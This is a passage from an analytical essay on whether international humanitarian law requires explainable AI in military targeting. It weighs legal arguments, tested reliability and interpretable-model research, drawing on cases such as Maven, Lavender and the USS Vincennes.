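The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Sullivan thinks AI holds the greatest promise here, since it can find patterns in vast amounts of data. An officer who receives a nomination for a tank in open desert can check it by looking at the image. It is harder to check whether a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The US naval handbook that Sullivan quotes acknowledges that international law doesn't define direct participation, and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A system might flag a man because he carried a rifle to an ambush, which is good evidence that he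 took part. It might also flag him because he often telephones fighters, but that could equally describe a fighter's brother or, as Ahmad Zaidan argued in his own case, a journalist. An officer who doesn't know why the system flagged the man has hardly made a determination of her own.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Sullivan accepts that AI may estimate civilian harm very accurately. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on a commander's aims and changes as the war changes. He cites Canada's position that a commander needs an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what the attack will contribute, and a German statement that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing military advantage. He argues that if a black box has already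 weighed harm against advantage, the commander has lost control of the assessment, perhaps without knowing it.

These two statements support a requirement for human judgement more clearly than one for explanation. A simple published formula for military advantage would conflict with the German position as much as a neural network would. A commander could also meet the Canadian test without understanding the model at all, if he knew what the building was and why destroying it would help.

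The case for explanation is stronger for the estimate of civilian harm. Standard estimation methods often leave out secondary explosions, which caused many of the deaths at Hawija. A commander who knows about this gap can allow for it when the target is a bomb factory. If an opaque model predicts three civilian deaths, he can't tell whether that figure includes secondary explosions or whether he should raise it.

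People can let a number replace their judgement even when they understand what it means. American forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level. The military did not intend it as a legal limit, but critics argued that it made deaths below the threshold seem acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, find that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI systems and doubt that it is technically possible. Even if a system explained its estimate of civilian harm, the commander would still have to decide what is excessive.

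Sullivan's argument is strongest on precautions. Besides verifying the target, attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he links to the need for continuous situational awareness. Article 57 also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. To do that, an officer has to recognise which new information matters. Suppose she learns an hour before the strike that the rooftop antenna belongs to a taxi company. This is critical if the score depended on the antenna, but much less so if it depended on an intercepted order from inside the building. Without an explanation, she might let the strike go ahead because she did not realise that the main evidence for it was no longer valid.

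### Testing the premises

Few lawyers dispute that attackers must verify their targets. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the duty to take feasible precautions is widely regarded as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The Pentagon's own manual requires such precautions.

The second premise, that verification requires knowing why the system nominated the object, is much easier to attack. Commanders have always relied on sources they cannot explain. A pilot may not know how her radar processes signals, and a commander may never learn an informer's name, yet nobody thinks this alone makes their attacks unlawful. They have to verify the target itself. If it is a building, analysts can watch it with a drone and see armed men going in and out without knowing why anyone first suspected it.

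Supporters reply that people can question a human source. An intelligence officer can ask the informer how he knows that the building is a command post, and whether he saw the guards himself or heard about them from a cousin. Engineers can explain a radar, and it measures something like position or speed, whereas the 0.87 is a conclusion about what a building is for. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Articles of War, 2026) that others can usually identify, understand and learn from human mistakes, but that doing so with AI's mistakes may be impossible or take too long to be useful.

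This reply is good but incomplete. The commander seldom meets the informer and typically reads a report with one grade for the source's past reliability and another for the credibility of the information. The first grade is a track record, much like a test result. Questioning the informer mainly helps establish where the information came from. That matters because a second piece of evidence adds little if it comes from the same place as the first. The officer might see that the nomination agrees with the radio intercepts and believe that she has two sources, when the model had based its score on the same intercepts. The ICRC tells users to cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, but users can't do this properly unless they know what went into the model. A list of inputs would often be enough, and is far easier to produce than a faithful account of how a neural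 network weighed them.

The second premise therefore seems right only in a narrower form. An officer needs to know the basis of a nomination when she has little other evidence, or when she can't tell whether her other evidence is independent.

The third premise understates what people can know about an opaque model. They may know its inputs and its error rate in similar terrain, and testers can change an input and see how the score changes. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough. He worries that a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He does not settle the question, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where errors would do more harm.

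The conclusion depends heavily on the word "alone", and militaries generally say that people check what their software recommends. The best-known reports to the contrary concern Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, often only to confirm that the person was male. They reportedly knew that the system made errors, which the magazine put at about one case in ten. The Israeli military responded that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

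If the reporting is accurate, this is close to the breach that the argument describes. Article 50 would be relevant too, since a known error rate of 10% leaves some doubt about every person on the list, and a longer check could have resolved much of that doubt. But the officers did wrong by skipping that check, and an explanation beside each name would not have made 20 seconds enough time for it.

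Critics can also point out that the protocol never mentions explainability. Supporters answer that the duty follows from verification, just as attackers must consult a current map although the treaty doesn't mention maps. That is sound, but it makes the duty conditional, because an attacker who can verify the target in some other way does not need the model's reasons. Sullivan observes that NATO's revised AI strategy sets no goals for explainability and that the Political Declaration omits it, and he regards both as a retreat from an important principle. These omissions are also some evidence against the supporters' argument, because they suggest that governments do not think existing law requires explainability.

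Other lawyers start from the same duties but are more optimistic about AI. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises an argument by Megan Ezekannagha about attacks on enemy artillery. She agrees that new systems do not change what the law requires, but thinks that, if used properly, they can improve compliance by helping soldiers validate targets and by reducing uncertainty. This is plausible for artillery, which reveals its position when it fires, but less obvious for a building whose purpose the system has to infer.

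### When opacity matters in a weapon's life

Sullivan focuses on the decision to attack. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) find that the need for explanation changes over a weapon's life, from development to the investigation of its failures. They write about physical weapons and exclude software that only supports decisions.

During development, the main danger is a weapon that is unlawful in itself because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb in 1995, which the Yugoslav tribunal considered too inaccurate to hit particular targets in the city. Engineers can measure how widely a rocket scatters, but an opaque AI system's good results on test data may not carry over to the battlefield, and testers cannot list every situation in which it might fail. Kwik and Van Engers cite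 a standard under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Taken literally, this could rule out much of machine learning. But they also accept that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy and that one malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful, and they leave it to states to decide what error rate is tolerable. They want designers to make systems interpretable at this stage, while testers can still find and correct errors in what a model has learned.

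Before deploying a weapon, a commander must foresee what it will do in a particular place and how the enemy might try to fool it. Kwik and Van Engers think he needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon behaves in such conditions, not an explanation of the algorithm, since nobody can realistically audit software when lives are at stake. The testers have to tell him about the weapon's weaknesses. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators later found that its designers had paid too little attention to discovering its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them. This part of the analysis counts against Sullivan, because it suggests that the moment of attack is a poor time to demand an explanation of a model's decision.

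After an attack, states have to stop violations from recurring and prosecute the most serious ones. Investigators need to know what went wrong, which is difficult to find out with an opaque model and harder if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. A state that cannot find the cause can still withdraw the weapon, as Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge.

Prosecution is a bigger problem, since most serious crimes require proof of what the accused knew or intended. Michael Coscia, an American trader, was convicted over an algorithm that misled the market by placing orders he meant to cancel. The appeals court relied on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had only told it to maximise profit and it had learned this tactic by itself, a conviction would have been much less likely. The opacity of a military system could protect a commander in the same way. This would leave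 victims with no one to hold criminally responsible, but it would not show that using the weapon was unlawful.

Kwik and Van Engers conclude that "an argument could be made" that states cannot use fully opaque systems while complying with IHL. The claim is limited to fully opaque systems. Opacity comes in degrees, and with some black boxes people can at least roughly rank the variables that matter.

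### What a weapons review needs to know

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The reviewer of an opaque system needs to know its intended task and surroundings, how often it errs there, which conditions degrade its performance, and whether it will keep learning after approval. Boothby adds that testers must check whether the system reliably warns its operator of problems such as corrupted software or an enemy hack. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

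Reviewers can learn most of this from tests, but explanations of sample outputs can reveal faults that tests miss. For example, a model may do well only because most of its pictures of command posts date from the same winter. A reviewer who discovers this can approve the system with conditions, such as a ban on using it in summer or without a second source. The commander can follow these conditions without knowing anything about the model.

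The review matters more because Boothby thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within any limits the review sets. There is some precedent for such trust. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. A committee that advised the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew should not be blamed, nor senior leaders held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them false information. But it also said commanders must have an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. If the same approach applies to AI, an officer may often be entitled to trust a target nomination, and the duty to understand the model falls mainly on the people who choose, test and approve it.

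For decision-support software, that review may never take place, or may examine the wrong thing. Article 36 does not mention such software, though the ICRC says that states must review it when it forms part of the process by which they use a weapon. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could pass a formal review. They think the main problem is how the military used them, at a speed and volume that made compliance harder. They call models that nobody can interrogate "ill-suited" to military decisions, which is again milder than unlawful, and suggest that reviews may have to continue after a system enters service. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting, so a reviewer who had approved it for sorting drone footage would have had no reason to ask how it ranked buildings for attack.

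## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Commanders already rely on radar that they cannot explain, and the philosopher Wood thinks they can treat most military AI the same way. He wants engineers to have explainable systems wherever possible, but he argues that explanations do little to help the people who use those systems in war. He assumes that militaries act in good faith, review their weapons as the law requires, and set them to avoid attacking the wrong objects even if that means missing some real targets.

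### Weapons that need no explanation

Some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by vibration, sound or radar, and contain no AI. Soldiers have to know when such a munition works and when it is likely to cause an accident, and training can teach them this without teaching them engineering. Other weapons contain AI simple enough for people to understand already. A demand for explainability would change little for either kind of weapon.

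Wood also thinks opacity can be harmless where mistakes are unlikely. In the Pentagon's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots outperformed humans in several aspects of close-range air combat. Some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but a system fighting enemy jets is unlikely to pick a civilian target. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses similar thinking about a war at sea, where the US military might accept more errors from an algorithm once commercial ships have had time to leave. The two-storey building on the edge of town is a harder case, since most buildings like it are homes.

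### What a handler knows

If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. Engineers could try to explain its behaviour in advance, but they would have to cover every combination of angle, temperature and light in which it might encounter a target. The list would either be too long to use or leave out the combination that mattered. A human supervisor can read an explanation but has little time. A short explanation may omit the factor that is misleading the system, and the supervisor may need to be a computer scientist to understand a full one.

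Wood thinks someone using the system mainly needs to predict what it will do in a given situation. He discusses an example from Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote about predictability for the UN's disarmament research institute. In it, a drone maps a network of tunnels, and its operators can't foresee its exact actions because they don't know what is down there. Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers sent on the same mission. He thinks people need to be able to say how the drone would react if it met a particular obstacle.

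Wood's model for this kind of knowledge is the handler of a combat assault dog. The handler can't inspect the dog's mind, but he knows when the dog is reliable, when it may surprise him and when it will predictably misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this one less well. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including the kind that means Buddy knows there is food nearby. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with.

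Wood therefore wants dedicated handlers for individual AI systems or small groups of them, ideally trained together with the system. He worries that explanations could undermine this. A military might assume that anyone with general training can switch to an unfamiliar system by reading its explanations, or might treat explainability as an "ethical check box". Experiments can test this prediction about how people behave.

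He also points to the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Engineers could have explained how the ship's Aegis combat system worked, and its data correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machine, and between units, rather than opacity.

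The comparison with dogs suits a weapon with a small crew better than it suits Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users and reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Few of those users can know the models behind it as a handler knows a dog. They also get much worse feedback. A handler sees at once when his dog bites the wrong person, but an analyst who forwards a target nomination may never learn what was in the building, so she could use the system for years without finding out when to doubt it.

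### The comparison with medicine

In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge opaque AI by careful tests of whether it works, because medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.

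He also warns that a plausible theory can mislead. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, draws a parallel with radiology, where software can look for tumours and fractures first while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. She is a former analysis director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Project Maven's computer-vision work. She considers the technology mature and notes that intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, expecting it to be accurate, explainable and hard to deceive all at once.

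The medical argument depends on the quality of the trials, however. Patients in a good trial resemble the patients who will later take the drug, and doctors follow up to see who recovers. A militia can deliberately mislead a targeting system by moving its antenna or building a decoy, a problem that doesn't arise when doctors X-ray a broken bone. After a strike, there may also be nobody who can safely check what the building was.

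### What a 95% success rate leaves out

Maven is used on so many targets that even a low error rate matters. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The declaration gives no basis for estimating how many of those targets were correct.

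Suppose a system makes 2,000 target nominations and 95% are correct, which leaves about 100 wrong. If human analysts would have made 200 mistakes, the system's lower error rate is a good reason to use it. But an officer looking at a nominated two-storey building can't tell from the 95% figure whether that nomination is one of the errors.

Calibrated scores could help her without explaining anything. Suppose the system gives 1,600 nominations a score of 0.99 and the other 400 a score of 0.79. If the scores are calibrated, about 16 nominations in the first group and 84 in the second are wrong, the same total of 100. Analysts who have time to check only 400 nominations would come across about 20 of the errors if they chose at random, but about 84 if they checked the lower-scoring group.

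Useful confidence scores must be calibrated and also separate good nominations from bad ones. A system that scored every nomination 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores would not help anyone decide what to check. Pierson observes that there is only "limited doctrine" on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty in operations, so even with useful scores, two officers might treat the same 0.79 quite differently.

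A score also doesn't show an analyst what to check once she opens a file, whereas an explanation that mentions the rooftop antenna does. The group that scored 0.99 still contains 16 errors, but the score gives her no reason to open those files. Other information about a case might give her one, such as the age of the newest photograph or a school's name on a current map.

### When the war differs from the test

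A good test result can be misleading even if the model performs as well in war as it did in the test. Suppose that it flags 90% of command posts and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings. Testers show it 500 of each, and it flags 450 command posts and 25 other buildings, so about 95% of the buildings it flags are command posts. An army then runs it over a town with 20 command posts among 10,000 buildings. It flags 18 command posts and 499 other buildings, so only about 3% of the buildings it flags are command posts. Calibrated scores fail in the same way, because testers calibrated them on a set in which half the buildings were command posts. An army can correct for this if it knows roughly how many command posts the town has, but it may be using the system to find that out.

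The model may also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce wrong outputs in another and still assign them high confidence. If so, its confidence scores are least trustworthy where an officer most needs a warning.

The best-known public results for Maven illustrate the problem. In early tests, Just Security reports, it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The press had these figures by early 2024, so they are a poor guide to the current system. They also measure how well Maven recognises a tank, not what share of its target nominations are correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older but higher figure of about 80% accuracy a week into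 the first combat trials, when the algorithm looked for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The tasks and conditions were different, so the lower figures don't mean that Maven got worse.

More recent claims are favourable but vague. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement in performance since exercises in 2023 and 2024, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven succeeded in improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Neither gives accuracy figures. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with analysts. Officials may have one, but outsiders can't judge Maven by its tested reliability.

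There is also little evidence from actual operations. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after AI was introduced, though AI may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a system that finds objects faster will also spare more civilians.

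Engineers can adapt a model to new conditions. Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, recounts that the AI available to American forces early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was poorly suited to the country, to snow and to tanks. The forces gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Pierson wants the Pentagon to approve computer vision on the understanding that it will keep changing, because models trained on fixed data soon become obsolete as enemies modify their equipment. His proposal is sensible, but test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers replace that version overnight, somebody has to test the new one, and a handler's familiarity with the old one may mislead him.

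Testing every version thoroughly would take many trials. A system that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent cases all right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers therefore need roughly 300 cases without an error, under one set of conditions, before they can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. To cover every combination of five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three types of target, they would need 18,000 cases, and the enemy could still invent a decoy that wasn't in any of them.

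### Human error as the benchmark

One bill in Congress would write a version of the reliability standard into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced in March, would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defence secretary could waive the ban for a system for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, but would have to certify that the system is no more likely than trained operators doing equivalent work "under equivalent conditions" to produce a result the commander did not intend. Congress would also receive test results showing that the system misidentifies targets no more often than those operators do.

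By this measure, the early version of Maven would have failed on tanks, because its error rate was 40% and the analysts' was 16%. But the test applies only to autonomous weapons that receive a waiver, so it would not cover Maven's recommendations to people. Requiring "equivalent conditions" is useful because it would stop the Pentagon from comparing a model's results in clear weather with analysts' results in snow, and would make it measure how often its own people are wrong.

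A system that matches the human error rate can still make many more errors in total. According to CSIS, the pace of the first day in Iran, more than 1,000 targets, was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. If 5% of targets were wrong at either pace, 100 targets a day would include five mistakes and 1,000 would include 50.

Any such standard needs people to do the testing, and the Pentagon has been cutting its testing staff. Its independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink because he thought some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former senior officials warned that this could remove an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's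 Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though the staff cuts were only one of several reasons.

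The Arms Control Association reported in the summer of 2026 that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. At about the same time, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have made the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". An office with half its former staff would struggle to do that. Wood's position requires more testing than militaries do now, so these cuts weaken the practical case for it, even if he is right in principle.

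### Faults that good results can hide

Explanations can expose the danger Boothby described, that a system reaches right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They found that a network could tell which hospital system almost any image came from, partly from the metal markers technicians place in the picture. Since pneumonia was far more common among the images from one hospital than from another, a network could do well by recognising the hospital. Networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

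A targeting model trained mostly on winter pictures of command posts could take a similar shortcut and identify them by the snow on their roofs. An engineer who noticed this could correct it before anyone used the model in a war.

Wood can accept all of this, because he holds that explanations help designers find faults and troubleshooters work out what went wrong. An officer doesn't need to study the model's use of snow if engineers have fixed it or a reviewer has restricted where she may use the system. Zech and colleagues needed a test as well as an explanation. Testing the networks on images from other hospitals exposed the drop in performance, and analyzing what the networks had learned helped explain it.

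His answer works less well for a misleading cue that engineers have no reason to remove. Rooftop antennas may be good evidence of a command post in most towns, so a model that relies on them could pass every test and still nominate a clinic with a rooftop antenna as a target. A general warning about the model would not alert anyone to that particular error, but an explanation of the clinic's score might.

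## The view that only directly readable models should be used

Testing and after-the-fact explanation both leave the opaque model in place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing it with an interpretable model. Most of her examples come from courts, hospitals and lending, but her argument covers high-stakes decisions in general.

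Engineers can build a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simple model agreed with the opaque one in every respect, nobody would need the opaque one. The explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, so if they agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an officer can't tell which.

This argument works best against explanations that are themselves models, such as surrogate decision trees. The antenna test on the two-storey building shows only that the score falls without the antenna. That finding can be true even though the test could not replace the model. Rudin replies that partial explanations often leave out too much to be useful. A heat map, for example, may show which part of an image affected the output but not how the network used it.

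A simple model can also match another system's outputs and still explain them incorrectly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a simple model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

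Rudin also thinks opaque models work badly for people who have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS's inputs leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't realise this. With a readable model, a judge could see the omission and allow for it.

### A points table for an approaching aircraft

One kind of model that Rudin recommends is a scoring system, which adds up small whole numbers. Doctors have long used such tables to estimate risks. An invented one for a warship might rate an approaching aircraft like this:

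| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed above 900 km/h | +2 |
| Altitude below 3,000 m | +2 |
| Heading within 10 degrees of the ship | +2 |
| No transponder reply | +3 |
| Civilian transponder reply | −3 |

A transponder is a radio device on an aircraft that answers a signal with the aircraft's identity. If an aircraft scores 6 points or more, the system recommends that the commander treat it as a threat.

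The first aircraft is flying level at 1,050 km/h at an altitude of 1,500 m, almost straight at the ship, and does not reply. It scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9. The second is flying towards the ship at 650 km/h at an altitude of 2,400 m and also does not reply. It scores 0 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the system flags both.

An officer notices that the second aircraft is climbing. The table adds two points for low altitude whether an aircraft is climbing or diving, although every airliner leaving a nearby airport has to climb through the first 3,000 m. The airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down was also climbing. The officer can contest that line of the table without an engineer's help, and a weapons reviewer could have done so years earlier. If the line read "below 3,000 m and not climbing", the second aircraft would score 5 and the system would not flag it, while the first would still score 9. If an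 opaque model had rated the second aircraft 0.81, the officer could still have said that it was climbing, but she wouldn't have known whether the rating already took that into account.

Being able to read the table doesn't make it right. She might also ask why silence is worth three points and not two. In Rudin's scoring systems, an algorithm chooses the points from past cases. In simplified form, it looks for the table with the lowest value of

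error rate + λ × number of lines

where λ is the accuracy that the designers will give up to make the table one line shorter. If λ is 0.01, a line has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to stay in. This keeps the table short, but it can remove a line that rarely matters and matters enormously when it does. If only one aircraft in 500 is a climbing airliner with a broken transponder, a correction for climbing can reduce the error rate by at most 0.2 points, and the algorithm would leave it out. Designers can give extra weight to errors that would kill civilians, but they have to think of it first.

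An enemy who obtains the table can also read it. Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defence against people who game a model, because a well-designed one should reward real improvement. A person should be able to raise her credit score only by becoming more creditworthy. This reasoning doesn't carry over to war, because the pilot of the first aircraft could transmit a false civilian reply and lower his score from 9 to 3 without becoming any less dangerous. The same trick might deceive an opaque model, but he would be less sure that it would work.

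### The evidence from tables of data

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrated this idea in its 2016 call for research on explainable AI with a chart showing more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of arrests. She reports that three rules predicted new arrests in records from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but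 an interpretable model did as well.

The COMPAS comparison provides little evidence about how well three rules would perform against a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison does show that a secret model can be needlessly complicated.

Her work on New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. When her team used different algorithms to predict failures from the same data, their performance differed by 1% at most. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. The team's most accurate models were also simple. An armed force with an old database of buildings might benefit in the same way, because if a readable model gave a school points for being part of a naval base, someone might ask when that entry was last checked.

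Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect good interpretable models. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin says only that she suspects this is often true. The argument may apply particularly well to hostile aircraft, because a navy has few past attacks to learn from and many models would fit them. For the same reason, though, the navy couldn't be confident that any of those models would work in the next war.

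Much military data could go into tables, including aircraft tracks and the telephone records that SKYNET searched. For such data, the burden of proof should probably fall on whoever wants to use an opaque model. Rudin proposes two rules that would place it there. The stricter would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

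### Images and signals

Images don't come with ready-made variables that a readable rule could use. A drone photograph is a grid of pixels, and a rule that added two points whenever pixel 40,312 was bright would be readable but useless. Radar returns and recorded sound pose much the same problem. Kwik and Van Engers expect this to push armed forces towards opaque models, because militaries want AI to take on more complex tasks in crowded and changing surroundings, where rules are hard to write.

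Designers of interpretable vision models put a readable layer inside a neural network. Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It identifies a sparrow by scoring how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble typical examples, then adding up the scores. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on.

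Another design, the concept bottleneck, rates an image on concepts that people have named, such as "antenna" or "armed guard", then classifies it from those ratings. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the names can be meaningless. When they replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

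Many recent concept bottleneck models compute the class as W₂W₁f(x), where f(x) is the network's numerical summary of the image, W₁ turns the summary into concepts and W₂ turns the concepts into a class. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can reach the same answers even if the numbers in between don't match their concept labels. An officer might read "antenna: high" on her screen when the number had nothing to do with antennas. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to prevent this. They also train the model to imitate an opaque model, which narrows the accuracy gap often found between the two types.

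Even a sensible set of concepts can carry hidden information. If a model passes on a probability of 0.63 for an antenna, the exact figure may also reflect other features of the image. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), this leakage raises accuracy but can make the explanation unfaithful. Models that pass on only yes or no leak much less but are also significantly less accurate.

Some useful features may not have names. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) argues that concept bottlenecks are limited in specialised fields because they are built on the assumption that people can put every important visual feature into words. For example, a faint heat pattern might distinguish a working radar from a decoy even though analysts have no word for it.

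### Language models with readable parts

Directly readable models can be much less accurate on text. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) tests a model that classifies documents by comparing them with learned examples. It sorted texts into 20 topics with 17.8% accuracy, against 57.2% for a more conventional model, and scored 69.8% against 84.9% on film reviews. When the researchers kept the same compressed version of each text but used an ordinary output layer, the score on film reviews rose to 85.1%. On that task, the loss came from the comparison with examples, the part meant to make the decision readable.

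Other designs do much better. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. A layer near the end expresses the model's internal state as a sum of concepts, so the score for each possible word splits exactly into three parts:

word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

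The library of named concepts has more than 33,000 entries. The model learns the unnamed ones without labels, and the remainder is whatever the concepts miss. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding this layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of that gap may be due to the smaller training run, so 10% is not a reliable measure of how much readability reduces performance.

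It is also only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues attribute 87.6% of the model's output to concepts, but that figure includes unnamed concepts, so the readable share is smaller. A conventional neural network still determines which concepts apply. The April 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* rates several other designs as roughly level with opaque models, but some of them also let information bypass the named concepts.

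Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner workings readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on computer code and forced most of the connections to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest model. They could then trace how a model used 12 components and 9 connections to choose the right closing quotation mark. The circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

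Researchers examined another circuit, which counted brackets by taking an average over the text, and predicted that a very long list would cause the model to make mistakes. Tests confirmed this. Both a weapons reviewer and an enemy would want to predict failures this way. The long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, so keeping a model opaque does not reliably protect it.

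These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. There has been some progress since. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining connections one at a time. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, finds that it is still hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

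The penalty for using a readable model ranges from almost nothing, on some tables of data, to about 40 percentage points of accuracy on one text task, or a thousandfold increase in computing power. It depends heavily on the data and on how much of the model people want to read. None of these experiments used military data. To measure the penalty for drone video, a state would have to build a good interpretable model and test it against its best opaque one, which is roughly what Rudin's milder rule would require.

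### Weighing accuracy against explanation under IHL

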